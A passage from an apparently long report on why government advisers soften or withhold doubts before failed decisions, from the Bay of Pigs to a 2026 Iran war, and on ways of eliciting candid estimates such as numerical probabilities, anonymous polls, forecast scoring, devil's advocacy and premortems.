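Most of these advisers softened a doubt, shared it with too few people, or lost control of how it was worded when somebody else wrote the summary. None of them clearly told the leader that a plan would work while privately expecting it to fail. Nearly all of them could tell that the people above them wanted to go ahead.

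The advisers had different reasons for holding back, though. Schlesinger thought nobody would listen to him, while Dulles thought Kennedy might listen and cancel the landing. Economists have described several ways sensible advisers end up hiding what they know, and each explains some of the cases much better than others.

### Telling the boss what he already thinks

In Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), employees conform to their supervisors' opinions because the supervisors can assess the work only against their own judgement. *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias, explains the model in plain language with a military example.

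Suppose a leader wants to know how long a landing force will need to take its objective. His own rough guess is ten days. He asks an adviser to study the question and wants to reward her for working hard. He can't wait for the landing to find out who was right, so he compares her answer with his guess. This is a reasonable test as long as she doesn't know his guess, because they are estimating the same thing and a careful answer will usually be closer to his than a careless one.

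The adviser's study suggests the campaign will take twenty days. If she has no idea what the leader thinks, she should report twenty, because her best estimate of the truth is also her best estimate of his guess. But if she has heard him talk about "a ten-day operation", she'll do better by reporting a number in between, such as fourteen. He then treats her answer as independent support for a short campaign, even though it partly reflects his own opinion.

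A boss in this position ought to hide his opinion for as long as he can. Overcoming Bias objects that real bosses with yes-men usually make their views clear. It suggests that they may want to show dominance, or that their own bosses judge them by whether their staff agree. Johnson and Trump fit the objection better than the model. Johnson gave his aide Moyers a mocking nickname for doubting the bombing, and Trump reportedly welcomed Netanyahu's plan before the American analysts had checked it.

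Prendergast concluded that a firm may do best to avoid incentive pay, so that employees have less reason to slant their reports. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can make an employee both work hard and report honestly. This may help a firm, but presidents reward advisers mainly with access, trust and promotion, which are hard to write into a contract.

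Of the five cases, Iraq fits the yes-man model best. Working-level analysts said managers rewarded judgements that matched the consensus, and nobody could check those judgements against the facts before the invasion. Challenger fits less well because, although Thiokol's managers gave way to a customer who had just shown displeasure, NASA could also judge their advice by whether the boosters worked. That would still have been a poor test of the engineers' judgement, since a risky launch can succeed.

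The model doesn't explain Dulles, because he was trying to steer Kennedy, not please him. It also doesn't explain people who enjoy disagreeing. Kim and Ryu, in *Yes-Men and No-Men*, describe a setting in which only the employee knows how good his information is, so he may try to seem capable by defying an instruction. A leader who praises dissent may therefore hear some objections from people who have no real doubts.

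### Following the advisers who spoke first

Advisers also watch each other. Scharfstein and Stein argued in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) that managers who care about their reputations will sometimes copy other managers' decisions and ignore important information of their own.

In a simple numerical example, half of all advisers are able and half are not, and nobody, including the advisers, knows which are which. An able adviser's private evidence about a plan is right 80 per cent of the time and a poor adviser's is right half the time, so the evidence is right 65 per cent of the time on average. Before anyone speaks, everybody gives the plan a 60 per cent chance of being good. The advisers care only about looking able, and they look able when they turn out to be right.

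1. The first adviser has favourable evidence. It raises her estimate from 60 to 74 per cent, and she endorses the plan.
2. The second adviser has unfavourable evidence. It exactly cancels the first adviser's, so his estimate goes back to 60 per cent. He is still more likely to be right if he endorses the plan, so he does.
3. The third adviser knows that the second would have endorsed the plan whatever his evidence was. She has learned nothing from him, so she is in the same position as he was and does the same.

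If the leader treats the five endorsements as independent opinions, he'll put the chance that the plan is good at 97 per cent. The chance is really 74 per cent, because only the first endorsement contained any information. If he had also known the second adviser's evidence, he would have put it at 60 per cent, which might have been too low for him to go ahead. The second adviser hasn't lied, since he does think the plan is more likely to be good than bad, but the leader never learns of the one piece of evidence that would have made him hesitate.

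In this version the advisers' errors are independent. Scharfstein and Stein thought that herding required able advisers to make some of the same mistakes. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a comment on the original paper, showed that this is needed only in a special case. Shared mistakes do give advisers a further reason to agree. Able people "observe a piece of the same truth", as Moreno de Barreda writes in *Reputational Herding*, a set of lecture slides. If two advisers disagree, people will suspect that at least one of them is poor, but if both endorse a plan that fails, they may look like able people misled by the same evidence.

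Even people who don't care about their reputations may copy each other because they think the earlier speakers' evidence outweighs their own. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this *statistical herding*. To the leader, it can look identical to copying done to protect a reputation, and with simple evidence like that in the example, the two can even produce the same decisions.

Researchers have found some support for reputational herding among stock analysts, whose records are much easier to check than those of presidential advisers. *Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* compared analysts who won an award with runners-up of similar ability, to see how a sudden change in reputation affected herding. The results were broadly consistent with the theory.

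Kennedy's meeting of 4 April 1961, where he polled his senior advisers in turn and nobody said no, seems to fit the model of reputational herding. Unlike groupthink, reputational herding doesn't need a close-knit group, so it suits advisers who hardly knew one another. But the evidence from that meeting also fits advisers who had no serious doubts and claimed them later. At Trump's meeting on 26 February 2026, everyone reportedly knew the others' positions already, so later speakers could have learned little from earlier ones. The Challenger engineers don't fit the model, because they argued against their managers for hours before they stopped.

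### Endorsing a bad plan to be believed next time

An adviser who wants exactly what the leader wants may still mislead him. Morris (2001) reached this conclusion in *Political Correctness* by building on Crawford and Sobel's model of cheap talk, messages that take no money or effort to send and that the listener can't verify. One of his examples is a Cold War analyst who favoured better relations with Cuba but didn't want people to think he was soft on communism.

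Suppose a leader thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that his adviser is unbiased and a 20 per cent chance that she is a dove, who will warn against any attack however good the plan is. Half of all attack plans are bad, and the adviser's private judgment of a plan is right 80 per cent of the time. An honest, unbiased adviser will warn about half the plans she sees and a dove will warn about all of them, so any warning makes the adviser seem more likely to be a dove.

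The table shows what the leader thinks of the adviser once he has heard this year's advice and knows how the plan turned out. It also shows how much she can influence him next year, when he again starts by giving a new plan a 50 per cent chance of being bad.

| This year's advice | Leader's probability that she is unbiased | Leader's probability that next year's plan is bad, if she warns against it |
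|---|---|---|
| Endorses the plan | 100% | 80% |
| Warns, and is right | 76% | 68% |
| Warns, and is wrong | 44% | 59% |

Even a correct warning lowers the leader's trust in the adviser from 80 to 76 per cent, since a dove would have given the same warning. If next year's decision matters much more than this year's, she can do more good by endorsing a plan she thinks is bad. If the leader realises that she might do this, he can no longer learn anything from her endorsements either. Morris showed that an unbiased adviser who cares enough about her reputation conveys no information.

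These figures leave out the benefits of paying attention to bias. A dove who worries about her reputation will sometimes endorse a good plan, and the leader gradually learns which advisers are doves. Morris found that these gains can be larger or smaller than the loss of honest advice, depending on the circumstances. So a leader who deliberately forgot who had opposed him wouldn't necessarily get better advice overall.

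Morris's argument gives a rational basis for Thomson's effectiveness trap, in which officials stay silent on one issue to keep their influence over the next. It also helps explain why Ball and Vance had so little effect when they did speak, since everyone expected them to object. McNamara had the opposite reputation, so a warning from him would have been harder to dismiss, though giving it might have used up that advantage.

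The argument that advisers hide their doubts to protect their influence explains little about Gray, who thought he had given a warning, or about the engineers at Thiokol, where nobody thought Boisjoly opposed launches in general. It also doesn't fit the Energy Department's analysts, who put their views on the aluminium tubes in writing.

### When an honest objection isn't worth the risk

The decision to speak can be reduced to a short calculation. Suppose an adviser thinks that if she objects to a plan, there is a 5 per cent chance that the leader will change his mind and a 30 per cent chance that she'll lose her job. If she cares about nothing else, she should speak only if:

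0.05 × value to her of changing the decision > 0.30 × cost to her of losing the job

She therefore has to care six times as much about changing the decision as about keeping her job. This holds even if she is certain that the plan will fail, because the 5 per cent is the chance that the leader will listen.

The calculation is very different for the country. If the plan would lead to 1,000 deaths, a 5 per cent chance of stopping it saves 50 lives on average, and most citizens would gladly risk an official's job for that. But the official bears all the risk of speaking, while the benefits go mostly to people she'll never meet.

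The same calculation suggests why doubters so often choose a private memo. Suppose a memo that only the leader sees has a 2 per cent chance of changing his mind and a 3 per cent chance of getting her fired. It is then worth writing if she values changing the decision more than one and a half times as much as keeping her job. The memo is less than half as likely to work, but her risk of losing the job falls by a much larger factor. Schlesinger in 1961 and McNamara in 1967 both ended up writing for the president alone.

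Objecting as a group can also be safer. Suppose five advisers have the same doubt, and if they all object together, there is a 40 per cent chance that the leader changes his mind and a 5 per cent chance that he fires any given one of them. Each would then agree to object if he valued changing the decision at least one eighth as much as keeping his job. If they don't know about each other's doubts, each faces the original odds alone and may well say nothing. Stevenson, Bowles and Schlesinger all opposed the Cuban landing, but none of them objected in front of the whole group.

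The adviser's figures may also be wrong. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* compares the choice to stay silent with this kind of calculation, but adds that frightened people recall more reasons to be afraid and so may exaggerate the danger. If the real risk to her job is 10 per cent instead of 30, she needs to value changing the decision only twice as much as keeping her job.

### Why ordinary employees keep quiet

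Few researchers can interview cabinet members about times they kept quiet, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary workplaces. *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* drew on interviews with 40 full-time employees, each lasting 25 to 45 minutes. Of these employees, 34 had at least once felt unable to raise an issue with a boss even though they thought it was important. Only about half said they were generally comfortable speaking up. They most often avoided raising a colleague's or boss's poor performance.

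The table lists the main reasons, each with the closest parallel from the five cases. The percentages add up to more than 100 because most people gave several reasons.

| Reason for silence | Share of interviewees | Closest parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Low rank, inexperience or short service | 32.5% | Schlesinger, a professor new to government |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% | Johnson's nickname for Moyers |
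| Damage to a working relationship | 27.5% | McDonald, who would have had to contradict his company in front of its customer |
| Speaking wouldn't change anything | 25% | The CIA official who thought the war would happen whatever Curveball had said |
| Punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% | Humphrey's exclusion from discussions on Vietnam, as a lesson to others |
| Harm to somebody else | 20% | McNamara's loyalty to Johnson |

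The order of the reasons means little, since 30 per cent is 12 people and 22.5 per cent is nine. The share who had kept quiet, 85 per cent, is probably higher than it would be among employees in general. The interviewees were part-time business students who volunteered for a study about speaking up, and people with a relevant experience to describe are more likely to volunteer.

Still, the interviews show why people can fear a label so strongly. Once colleagues think of someone as a troublemaker, they take his questions as attempts to cause trouble. They stop cooperating with him and leave him out of discussions, so he does his job less well. Thomson's colleagues worried about the same thing when they talked about losing their "effectiveness". Of the 34 interviewees who had kept quiet, 26 thought that other employees also knew about the problem and felt unable to raise it, so the boss may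 be one of the few people who don't know about it.

Sometimes people hold back without any such calculation. In 1970 the psychologists Rosen and Tesser named people's general reluctance to deliver bad news the *mum effect*, and later research attributed it to the discomfort of being the one who delivers it. The interview study also reviews older research in which employees played down bad news when reporting to superiors. They seemed to do this most when they were ambitious and didn't trust the boss, although the findings were inconsistent. McNamara fits the pattern of holding back with superiors, since he was blunter with his friends than with Johnson, and so does Caine, if he really was franker at the Pentagon than with Trump. But advisers can pass on even very unwelcome news without softening it. Ratcliffe was just as blunt with Trump about regime change as his analysts had been.

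Feeling powerless also keeps people quiet. Morrison, See and Pan linked the two in a laboratory experiment and two surveys, one of healthcare workers and one across many industries, according to a summary by NYU Stern. This explanation fits Schlesinger and the younger officials at Kennedy's meetings. It explains much less about McNamara, Dulles and Caine, who were among the most powerful officials in Washington.

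Bosses may not realise how much they discourage people from speaking up. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites an Industry Week survey of 845 line managers, in which only 29 per cent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly. In *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999), Amy Edmondson studied the opposite condition, psychological safety, which is a team's shared belief that its members can take risks in front of each other, such as admitting a mistake. Among 51 teams in a manufacturing company, those with more psychological safety discussed errors and asked for feedback more. The study can't establish which came first, since discussing errors calmly may also make a team feel safe.

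Johnson's outburst at the chiefs in November 1965, if it happened as the junior officer described, would have destroyed any sense that it was safe to speak up. Fear of speaking up is a weaker explanation for Challenger. Boisjoly and Thompson felt able to argue with their bosses, but the managers who heard their doubts didn't pass them on.

A group can also miss a problem even when everyone is willing to talk. In a *hidden profile* experiment, each member of a group gets some facts that all the others have and some that nobody else has, and the group can identify the best choice only by pooling them. Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 such studies, covering 3,189 groups, in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). Groups mentioned far more shared facts than unshared ones. Groups with hidden profiles were about eight times less likely to find the best answer than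 groups whose members all had the full information.

The Curveball case is almost a textbook hidden profile, since few officials knew both that he might be unreliable and how much depended on him. Vietnam fits worst, because by 1967 Johnson had received most of the important facts and estimates himself.

### Intelligence officials dismissed in 2025

Two episodes in the year before the Iran war gave American officials reason to think that unwelcome assessments could end careers. Each time, the government either cited something other than the assessment or gave almost no explanation.

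In May 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, fired Mike Collins, the acting chair of the National Intelligence Council, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. In *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused on assessing threats to US*, Lillis describes them as the council's top two career officials. About a week earlier, the government had released a declassified memo in which the council found no coordination between Venezuela's government and the gang Tren de Aragua. The finding contradicted statements the Trump administration had used to justify deporting Venezuelan immigrants.

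Gabbard's office said she had fired the two officials because they opposed Trump, according to PBS's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials, changes who preps Trump's daily brief* (2025). Lakeland Today's *Gabbard fires 2 top intelligence officials and will shift office that preps*, a longer version of the same agency story, adds that the office offered no examples. The office also said Gabbard was working with Trump to end the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. If the two officials had slanted their analysis against the president, firing them would have been a way to get more honest advice, but outsiders can't judge whether they had without examples.

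In August 2025 Hegseth fired Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. The agency's preliminary assessment was that American air strikes on three Iranian nuclear sites that June had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only months. Saudi Gazette's *Pentagon fires intelligence chief after Iran attack assessment* (2025) reports that Trump called this "flat out wrong" and insisted that the strikes had completely destroyed the sites. The Pentagon gave no official explanation for the firing, but Newser's *Hegseth Fires Top Pentagon Intelligence Official* (2025) reports that officials attributed it to a "loss of confidence".

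In *Statement of Senate Intel Vice Chair Warner on the Firing of Gen. Jeffrey Kruse* (2025), Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and political opponent of the president, accused the administration of treating intelligence as "a loyalty test". The assessment may not fully explain Kruse's firing. Military Times' *Hegseth fires head of Defense Intelligence Agency* (2025) reports that Hegseth also fired the head of the Navy Reserve and an admiral who oversaw the Navy's special forces, neither of whom ran an intelligence agency.

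According to the Washington Examiner's *Hegseth fires director of Defense Intelligence Agency*, the DIA had expressed only limited confidence in its findings. So the agency had done what critics of the Iraq Estimate wanted by giving an unwelcome judgement with the right caveat. If Kruse was fired because of the assessment, including the caveat didn't prevent it.

Officials could learn from the firings without knowing the true reasons for them. Several people in the interviews about silence had become cautious after watching what happened to colleagues, and Kruse was fired six months before the war with Iran, so Caine had time to think about it. But no public evidence shows that the firing influenced Caine, and an official can't work out from two episodes whether her own risk is 30 per cent or 3 per cent.

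The firings didn't silence everyone. Before the Iran war, the National Intelligence Council still doubted that an attack would change Iran's government, even though Gabbard had removed the council's leaders nine months earlier. Gabbard reportedly gave Trump her own warnings too. But the council may have softened other judgements that nobody has leaked.

### Five cases chosen because they went badly

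This report includes all five cases because they went badly, or in Iran's case have gone badly so far, so it is risky to conclude from them that hidden doubts cause disasters.

After almost any failure, people can find someone who had doubts. Suppose 20 people advise on a plan, and each has a 15 per cent chance of doubting it whether it is good or bad. The chance that at least one doubts it is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or 96 per cent. In that case, finding a doubter after a disaster is no evidence that the doubts were well founded, because there would nearly always have been one after a success too.

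To find out whether hidden doubts are associated with failure, researchers would also have to know how common they are before successes. If advisers hid serious doubts before 80 of 100 failed decisions, those doubts would be useless as a warning if they were equally common before successful decisions, but a leader would have good reason to look for them if they preceded only 20 of 100 successes. The five cases provide evidence only about failures, and they are far too few to show how common hidden doubts are before failed decisions.

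A fair comparison would start with decisions that weren't chosen for their results, such as every military operation that a government's leaders seriously considered over twenty years. Researchers would then need the private assessments that everyone involved wrote before each outcome, not just those of people who later became famous for dissenting. Ideally, the people judging how serious each doubt was wouldn't know how the operation ended. That would be hard to arrange for anything as well known as the Bay of Pigs, but easier for small operations that most people have forgotten.

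The list of cases would have to include plans that leaders rejected. When an adviser's doubts stop a plan, there is no disaster to investigate, so there is little record of successful candour. In July 2026, Trump postponed a much larger attack on Iran after Caine and Vance had objected to escalation. Even if they persuaded him, nobody will know what the attack would have achieved. Some of the plans that doubters have stopped would presumably have worked.

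It would also have to include doubts about plans that succeeded. In August 1950, members of the Joint Chiefs of Staff flew to Tokyo with serious doubts about General Douglas MacArthur's plan to land at Inchon, in Korea. The landing succeeded the next month. If it had failed, their doubts would probably be as well known as Gray's. The operation to capture Venezuela's leader in January 2026 would be another useful comparison, if anyone recorded doubts about it beforehand.

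One success doesn't prove a doubter wrong. In July 1985, Boisjoly wrote that he feared losing a flight, and the shuttle then flew safely several times before the Challenger disaster. To test advisers' judgment, researchers would need many doubts stated as probabilities. If advisers gave plans a 30 per cent chance of success and the true rate was 50 per cent, researchers would need about 45 such plans to have a good chance of detecting even an error that large. They couldn't include Gray's "fair chance" because he gave no figure.

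## Ways of getting doubts stated, and how well they work

In early 2011 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda, was living in a walled compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan, but nobody had identified him there. Before President Barack Obama decided whether to order a raid, his advisers told him in percentages how likely they thought bin Laden was to be there. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs had used words instead, giving the Cuban landing "a fair chance". Obama found the percentages confusing and said the question came down to a coin flip. He ordered the raid anyway, and American special forces found bin Laden in the compound and killed him.

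### The estimates Obama heard

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, take the figures from the journalist Mark Bowden's account of a meeting that March.

| Adviser | Chance that bin Laden was there |
|---|---|
| CIA officer leading the search | 95% |
| Most people at the meeting | About 80% |
| Michael Morell, the CIA's deputy director | 60% |
| "Red Team" of analysts, told to argue against the evidence | 30% or 40% |

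The bottom of the range is uncertain, since Bowden himself said 20 per cent in a radio interview that BTPM (2012) published.

Obama learned more from these numbers than he would have from words. On the scale American intelligence agencies use today, 60 and 80 per cent can both be called "likely", so in words Morell would have seemed to agree with the majority. His figure also gave people a reason to ask why he was less sure. Morell explained that everyone had the same intelligence but different past experience. He had worked on the CIA's assessment of Iraq's weapons, and he said the evidence for those weapons had been much stronger than the evidence about the compound.

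Obama complained that he was getting "not more certainty but more confusion". According to Hot Air's *Obama planned to try Bin Laden in federal court if he surrendered* (2012), which quotes Bowden, he concluded, "This is a flip of the coin." Friedman and Zeckhauser think the advisers should have combined their estimates before they reached him. If the four figures are equally believable, and the Red Team's is 40, the combined estimate is their average:

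(40 + 60 + 80 + 95) ÷ 4 = 69 per cent

By settling on 50 per cent, Obama gave the low estimates more weight than the high ones. Friedman told WUSF (2014) that the low estimates were the least credible, because the Red Team had been told to be sceptical. Leaving out the Red Team's figure raises the simple average from 69 to 78 per cent. The simple average also counts "most people" as one opinion, so an average of everyone at the meeting would probably have been higher than 69.

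The high estimate had problems too. Friedman and Zeckhauser suggest that the search leader may have become too attached to their own theory, or may have aimed high to persuade the president to act. An adviser who knows the decision maker will average four estimates can add 20 points to their own to raise the average by five.

Treating the odds as a coin flip may have done little harm in this case. Obama ordered the raid believing the chance was about 50 per cent, so he would presumably have ordered it at 69 per cent too. The confusion would have mattered more if he had needed, say, a 60 per cent chance to go ahead. He might also have meant that the plan had to be worth trying even if the odds were 50-50, which is a sensible test when advisers can't agree.

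### When to average estimates

Averaging advisers' estimates makes sense when they have seen the same evidence and differ only in how they weigh it. The average can be badly misleading when each knows something the others don't. Friedman and Zeckhauser imagine two analysts who both initially give a country a 5 per cent chance of attacking its neighbour. One learns that the country is secretly importing weapons and raises her estimate to 30 per cent. The other learns of unannounced air force exercises and raises his to 40 per cent.

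A leader who averages the analysts' estimates will put the chance of war at 35 per cent, but if their two pieces of evidence are independent, the chance should be higher. The first multiplies the odds of war by about 8 and the second by about 13, so starting odds of 1 to 19 become about 5.4 to 1, or an 84 per cent chance. The leader should therefore ask the analysts what they know before combining their numbers, and ideally have them share it with each other and estimate again.

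He also can't tell from an average whether to wait. Suppose his advisers put the chance that bin Laden is in the compound at 70 per cent and have run out of ways to learn more. Waiting would gain little. Now suppose they have a 35 per cent chance of confirming within a month that bin Laden is there, and a 15 per cent chance of ruling it out in that time. Their estimate today is still 70 per cent, but there is now a good reason to wait, unless bin Laden is likely to notice the surveillance and leave. Friedman and Zeckhauser want advisers to say how far their estimate could move and how soon, instead of calling their confidence "low", "medium" or "high".

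They also want the leader to receive only one combined probability. That would have spared Obama some confusion, but "69 per cent" would have hidden Morell's estimate and his reason for it. A leader who wants to hear doubts could ask for the average along with each adviser's estimate and a one-sentence explanation of it.

### How differently people read the same words

Sherman Kent, who ran the CIA's office for National Intelligence Estimates, found that his own colleagues disagreed about the odds expressed by a phrase they had approved. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, he recalls that an Estimate of March 1951 called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what odds this meant, Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of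 the board that had approved the wording, and their figures ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

Kent's remedy, published inside the CIA in 1964, was to tie a few words to numbers. "Probable" would mean about 75 per cent, give or take 12, and "probably not" about 30, give or take 10. He reserved "possible", and synonyms such as "could", for things whose odds nobody could estimate. By his rules, an adviser who gives a plan a 30 per cent chance should say that it probably won't work, rather than that it "could work", because she has an estimate. But Kent noted in a footnote that calling a 30 per cent chance "improbable" may sound more negative than the writer intends. The adviser can avoid both problems by giving the number.

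American intelligence agencies now use the scale in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Its seven bands are "almost no chance" (1 to 5 per cent), "very unlikely" (5 to 20), "unlikely" (20 to 45), "roughly even chance" (45 to 55), "likely" (55 to 80), "very likely" (80 to 95) and "almost certain" (95 to 99). Later amendments dealt with training and the analysts' ombudsman, and in July 2026 the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Community Directives* still listed the January 2015 text with no replacement.

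The directive also requires analysts to keep the likelihood of an event separate from their confidence in the evidence, and to tell readers about significant disagreements between agencies. It covers only intelligence analysis, so it doesn't require a general or a White House aide to say how likely a plan is to work.

Other organisations use the same words for different ranges. The last three rows come from *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*.

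| Scale | "Likely" or "probable" |
|---|---|
| Kent, 1964 | 63–87% |
| Directive 203 | 55–80% |
| NATO | 60–90% |
| European Food Safety Authority | 66–90% |
| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 66–100% |

An American analyst who thinks an attack has a 57 per cent chance can correctly call it "likely", but a NATO colleague who knows only the alliance's scale will think the chance is at least 60 per cent.

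Readers who don't know any of the scales use their own. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* concludes that each person interprets the words fairly consistently, but that interpretations differ a lot between people. One person may read "likely" as at least 50 per cent and another as at least 75. Publishing a scale doesn't help much. EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* reports that giving people a conversion table only slightly improved their reading of the climate panel's terms. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) says that people often ignore such guidelines.

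Putting numbers in the sentence works better than using words alone. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2023) showed 1,202 people an invented intelligence assessment that expressed probabilities in words, numerical ranges or both. Readers' interpretations matched NATO's scale significantly better when they saw numbers, with or without words.

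### Do numbers suggest too much precision?

In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages beside some of its judgements, after its directors wondered why analysts couldn't do what weather forecasters did. Marchio (2014) describes the trial in *If the Weatherman Can*. The agency surveyed 750 readers and got 128 replies, most in favour of the percentages. It extended the practice, but this seems to have faded by about 1980. The officials who had pushed for it had left, and some analysts feared that a percentage made a hunch look like a measurement. One analyst also blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track how accurate the judgements were.

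*Towards an evidence-based approach to communicating uncertainty in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, 2018) reports that Canadian analysts gave a similar reason for avoiding numbers. They worried that numerical estimates would mislead readers, and found it hard to calculate a figure when so much was unknown.

Stating an estimate in words instead of numbers makes it less clear without making it better founded, though a leader could take "62 per cent" too seriously. Friedman and Zeckhauser point out that "remote" could mean one in ten or one in a million. NASA's engineers and managers, whose estimates of the risk of losing a shuttle differed a thousandfold, could both have called it remote. Directive 203 wouldn't have helped them much, because its scale goes no lower than 1 per cent.

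In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman and colleagues took nearly 900,000 forecasts of world events and rounded them to the few levels that official vocabularies allow. The rounded forecasts were less accurate, so the forecasters' precision had contained information. This counts against the proposal in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* to cut the number of probability bands from seven to four. Fewer bands might be easier for readers to remember, however, which the study didn't test.

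An adviser can state the odds on a probability scale and still hide the assumptions behind them. Dulles could have told Kennedy that the Cuban landing had a 70 per cent chance of success without mentioning that he was counting on American troops.

### Writing estimates down before the discussion

If each adviser writes down her estimate before anyone speaks, she can't copy the others. In the earlier example of advisers who care about looking competent, one with unfavourable evidence endorsed a plan because the adviser before him had done so. If both had first written down honest estimates, the leader would have seen 74 per cent and 45 per cent, and known there was a disagreement to discuss.

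Researchers have tested the *Delphi method* more than most ways of getting doubts stated. In this method, developed at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. In *The Delphi Technique as a Forecasting Tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed the experiments and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Many participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so the advantage may be smaller for a war cabinet. It could also be larger, since students have less reason than ministers to please the person in charge.

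Because Delphi combines independent estimates, anonymity and revision, these studies can't show how much anonymity contributes. An anonymous poll should help most when many people share a doubt and each thinks they are alone. In *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards*, Westphal and Bednar (2005) found that directors of struggling firms underestimated how many of their colleagues shared their worries about strategy, which made them less likely to speak up. A quick anonymous poll would correct that mistake.

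But if one of six advisers writes "20 per cent" on an anonymous slip, the leader can't tell whether it came from his best-informed general or from the press secretary, and he can't ask the writer why. In a group that small, he may also guess who wrote it.

### Scoring forecasts over time

Scoring gives an adviser a reason to write down what she really thinks. The usual measure is the *Brier score*:

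Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose an adviser thinks a plan has a 30 per cent chance of success. If she says so, her expected score is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. If she says 60 per cent to please the leader, it is 0.3 × 0.4² + 0.7 × 0.6², or 0.30. Whatever her private estimate is, stating it gives her the best expected score.

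Over a few decisions, though, luck can hide the difference. If ten plans each have a 30 per cent chance of success and an adviser says 60 per cent every time, she still has a 15 per cent chance of getting a better total score than a colleague who honestly says 30. Leaders would do better to score advisers on many smaller questions, such as whether a government will fall by June, than on the few plans the leaders approve. Even then, an adviser who cares more about keeping her job than about her score may flatter the leader.

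The best evidence comes from a forecasting contest that the American intelligence agencies' research arm began sponsoring in 2011. According to the CIA's *Review War and Chance*, people who shared certain characteristics, including some training in numerical probability, were soon winning easily. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers and colleagues (2014) randomly assigned some forecasters to training and some to teams, and both improved accuracy. Because the organisers scored everyone, the contest is better evidence for training and teamwork than for scoring. The forecasters were also volunteers with no policy to defend.

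Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat has used numerical probabilities in its actual work, and the CIA's reviewer thought the results were very good. Its record shows that a working intelligence office can use such probabilities and check them afterwards, but not whether prime ministers made better decisions as a result.

### Real dissenters and assigned ones

A devil's advocate, someone appointed to argue against the plan, can probably raise objections without risking her career, but may not improve a group's thinking as much as a real dissenter does. *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared groups that included a person who really disagreed with the majority to groups in which the researchers had asked someone to play that part. Real dissent produced more original thinking, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate believed the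 arguments. In a related experiment, Nemeth and other colleagues found that listening to a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

These experiments measured people's thoughts, not whether they made good decisions. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) measured decisions in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*. Groups whose members disagreed at the start were more likely to find the best option, even when no member had favoured it at first. Disagreement seems to have made them share and examine more of their information.

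A devil's advocate may still be better than none. Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation alone. The Red Team probably helped Obama's advisers test their evidence, but its 40 per cent wasn't its honest estimate, and it was a mistake to treat that figure as comparable to Morell's. A leader could ask a devil's advocate for arguments and ask everyone, including the advocate, for a separate private estimate.

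### Imagining that the plan has failed

In a *premortem*, a method from the psychologist Gary Klein, the leader tells his advisers to imagine that it is a year later and the plan has failed disastrously. Each adviser then writes down why. Because the leader has asked for problems, an adviser can raise one without seeming disloyal.

Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem with 178 people who evaluated a university's plan for a flu epidemic. It lowered their confidence in the plan more than other exercises, such as listing pros and cons. That is useful if people are overconfident, as they often are. But the study didn't assess whether the plan was good, and a method that lowered confidence equally in good and bad plans wouldn't help a leader choose between them.

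A premortem also produces a list of risks much like the one Caine reportedly gave Trump, so advisers should finish by writing down how likely they think the plan is to work.

### When the leader stays out of the discussion

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, President Kennedy deliberately missed some of his advisers' meetings. Robert Kennedy wrote in *Thirteen Days* that people spoke more freely without the president there. The advisers split into groups, wrote papers recommending an air strike or a blockade, and criticised each other's papers. The president chose the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew its missiles.

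Having leaders withhold their opinions follows from Prendergast's model, in which a boss gets better information if his staff don't know what he thinks. Flowers tested something similar in a 1977 laboratory study of groupthink. Groups whose leaders held back their views and encouraged discussion proposed more solutions and mentioned more of the available facts than groups whose leaders stated a preference early. These results are evidence of fuller discussion, which is only indirect evidence of better decisions.

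The missile crisis is weak evidence that leaving the room helps. Kennedy's advisers had clear photographs of the missiles, and he had learned from the Bay of Pigs to distrust confident experts, so he might have chosen just as well if he had stayed. His own secret recordings show that he also attended many of the meetings and took an active part. When he was away, his brother Robert was usually there, and the others must have known that Robert would tell him what they had said. Leaving the room works even less well for a leader who has already told everyone what he wants.

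### Official channels for dissent

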